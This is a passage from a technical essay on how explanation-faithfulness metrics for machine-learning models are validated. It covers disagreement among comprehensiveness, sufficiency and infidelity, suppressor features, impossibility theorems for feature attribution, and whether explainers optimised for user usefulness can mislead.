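| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect? | No, since Δ ignores amounts and the model's internal route |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Weakly: Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.34 between two pixel metrics |
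| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | The model's reaction to unfamiliar fragments |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that we can observe? | Poorly, for the performance of people working with heatmaps |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what we already know? | Partly: optimising Δ recovered some planted rules but not others |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Developers can raise it by altering the classifier |

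*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that the usual quality measures capture coherence (the absence of contradictions) rather than correctness. If so, the measures could still help reject bad explanations, but a high score would not establish that an explanation is correct.

### What faithfulness leaves open

Construct validity assumes that we know roughly what the construct is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers had introduced tests of properties that they thought a good explanation should have, and these tests served as definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind them:

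- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They do not endorse these assumptions, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the third assumption, which is false even for the two redundant adjectives in "great superb film". The first assumption conflicts with the test for pathway rerouting. Two networks could give the same output for every input but use different internal channels, so switching off channels could produce different results for the same explanation.

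Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They want a graded definition, so that we can judge when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task, model or group of inputs. A metric suits this better than a definition of only the ideal explanation, because it also scores explanations that fall short.

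Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a different reason for the lack of a single definition. They argue that faithfulness is a common requirement that leaves three choices open:

1. which altered inputs to compare with the original;
2. which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
3. how to combine the results of the comparisons.

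Infidelity perturbs the input at random and measures how accurately, on average, the attribution predicts the model's response. When one passage is highlighted, comprehensiveness removes it from the text and measures how far the output falls, with a larger fall counting as better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order to another of the three. This happens in the earlier example, "great superb funny", when each explanation highlights one word. Deleting "funny" lowers the output by 0.10 and deleting "great" lowers it by 0.07, so highlighting "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness. But "great" alone gives an output of 0.80 and "funny" alone gives 0.50, so highlighting "great" scores better on sufficiency.

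On this account, neither metric is wrong. One measures how much the prediction would weaken without the word, and the other measures how much the word supports the prediction by itself. Low correlations between metrics are then weaker evidence of bad measurement than the validity table suggests, because the metrics may measure different things.

How an explanation will be used can settle some of these choices. American lenders who refuse a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed procedure, which selects a fixed number of reasons by their average contribution, measured with a version of the Shapley value. They find that the form and purpose of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others unresolved. Optimising a metric cannot resolve those either, because someone must make all three choices before the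 optimisation starts.

### Stating the problem before the metric

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think that the field works in the wrong order. Researchers design an algorithm and then look for uses, so that "the method defines the problem it solves". They complain, for example, that the LIME paper never states which features should be highlighted. LIME does have an explicit objective, which rewards fitting the model's outputs, so a better complaint is that nobody has shown that a good fit is what a doctor needs.

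They also argue that removal metrics share the limitations of the explainers. Suppose y is 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. Feature x₂ is noise unrelated to y, and feature x₁ is y − x₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the noise and leaves y. Haufe and colleagues call x₂ a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions without being informative itself. Age can be a suppressor if it is unrelated to a disease but affects the blood pressure reading that reveals the disease.

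Now take a sick patient with x₂ = 5, so x₁ = −4 and the model's output is 1. If we replace a removed feature with zero, the output is −4 with only x₁ and 5 with only x₂. Ranking x₂ first gives a Δ of 3, while ranking x₁ first gives −3. The explanation with the best score therefore puts the uninformative feature on top. (With x₂ = −5 the order is reversed.)

Haufe and colleagues would reject this explanation because they require any feature with non-zero importance to be statistically associated with the target. But it is a reasonable description of the model, since the output does depend on x₂. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on should see x₂, while including it could mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can therefore be the wrong one for a given purpose.

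Their remedy is a process with six steps:

1. Find out what information users need.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse the method mathematically.
5. Test it on data where the right answer is known.
6. Improve other properties, such as robustness.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble Zhou and Shah's approach, since both start with an explicit objective and then solve for it. Zhou and Shah, however, chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency as objectives partly because other researchers use them widely, whereas Haufe and colleagues would derive the objective from a user's question. They concede that no formal proof can show that a formal problem matches what people wanted, and recommend seeking agreement among experts from several disciplines.

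### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a mathematical reason to decide on the question first. They consider someone who uses an attribution to learn how a model's output responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. This person might ask whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances, or whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

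Their main theorem concerns explainers that satisfy two of the axioms described earlier, completeness and a version of linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The baseline must have some weight outside the range that the person is asking about.
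- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

No rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. When a rule decides between two kinds of behaviour, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for each kind add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

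To see why, take a model f with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. By completeness, the attribution is f(2) − f(0). Suppose one model equals x − 1 between 1.5 and 2.5, another equals 3 − x there, and both are 0 at the baseline. Both attributions are 1, but raising x slightly from 2 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. We can also give either model any attribution by changing its value at 0, without changing its behaviour near 2. With more features, we can let the model ignore all but one, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

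Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that a failure occurs in some neighbourhood, but here it occurs in the one the user asked about.

The theorem does not cover the beam search, because the beam search's values are not complete. Optimising Δ still would not solve the problem, because Δ depends only on the model's outputs with features present or removed. If removal sets x to 0, these outputs are f(2) and f(0), which are the same for both models. The gradient distinguishes the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

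A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often such failures occur, so the paper also reports experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. The experiments tested whether attributions revealed which direction to move a feature in, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The tabular results are more relevant to practice, because the image tests treated single pixels as features and people rarely ask how a prediction depends on one pixel.

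Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 model calls can detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases where changing the pixels by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. This result assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of calls needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

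This advice favours optimising for the task rather than for a general-purpose metric. Completeness is still useful to the insurance applicant, who needs amounts that add up. She would go wrong only if she used those amounts to predict the effect of a small change.

### Can usefulness become a target too?

Zhou and Shah also end with tasks, arguing that if definitions and metrics are interchangeable, we should judge explanations by their "demonstrable utility". Giving people an explanation should lead to a measurable improvement over giving them none or an existing kind. They suggest testing three uses: finding spurious correlations during development, auditing fairness before deployment, and helping people make decisions afterwards. They acknowledge that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of these, and they expect different explainers to suit different uses.

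*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of the target group understand something. Under this definition, a heatmap that failed to help would not be an explanation. This joins definition and evaluation more closely than the duality does, but it still requires a separate proof of correctness.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that user performance should not count as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking words, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

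An optimiser could produce a system like the following. Suppose a classifier with two classes gets 200 of 1,000 reviews wrong. A second network, trained to spot likely errors, flags 100 reviews, of which 80 are errors. If the explainer highlights punctuation on those 100 and users reverse the answers, they correct 80 errors and introduce 20. This helps users, because the total falls from 200 errors to 140. It is another case of encoding, but here the highlighting signals whether to trust the prediction.

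If users only want fewer errors, the only problem with this is the label, and a plain confidence score would do the same job without being called an explanation. The problem is more serious when users need to know the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse for her than none. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise treat studies with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help, but want to keep them separate from tests of faithfulness.

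So explainers can be optimised for usefulness, and the choice of task determines how much harm that does. One safeguard is to choose tasks that people can do well only if they learn how the model works. For example, the tester could show someone an explanation of the model's output on "great superb film" and ask what the output would be if both adjectives were deleted. If the tester chooses the deletion after the explainer has finished, the explainer cannot simply encode the answer and has to convey something about how the model behaves under many possible deletions.

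Such a test is harder to optimise than Δ because every trial needs a person. But a developer could train a model to predict users' answers and optimise the explainer against its predictions. The explainer could then compute its own score, as it can with Δ.
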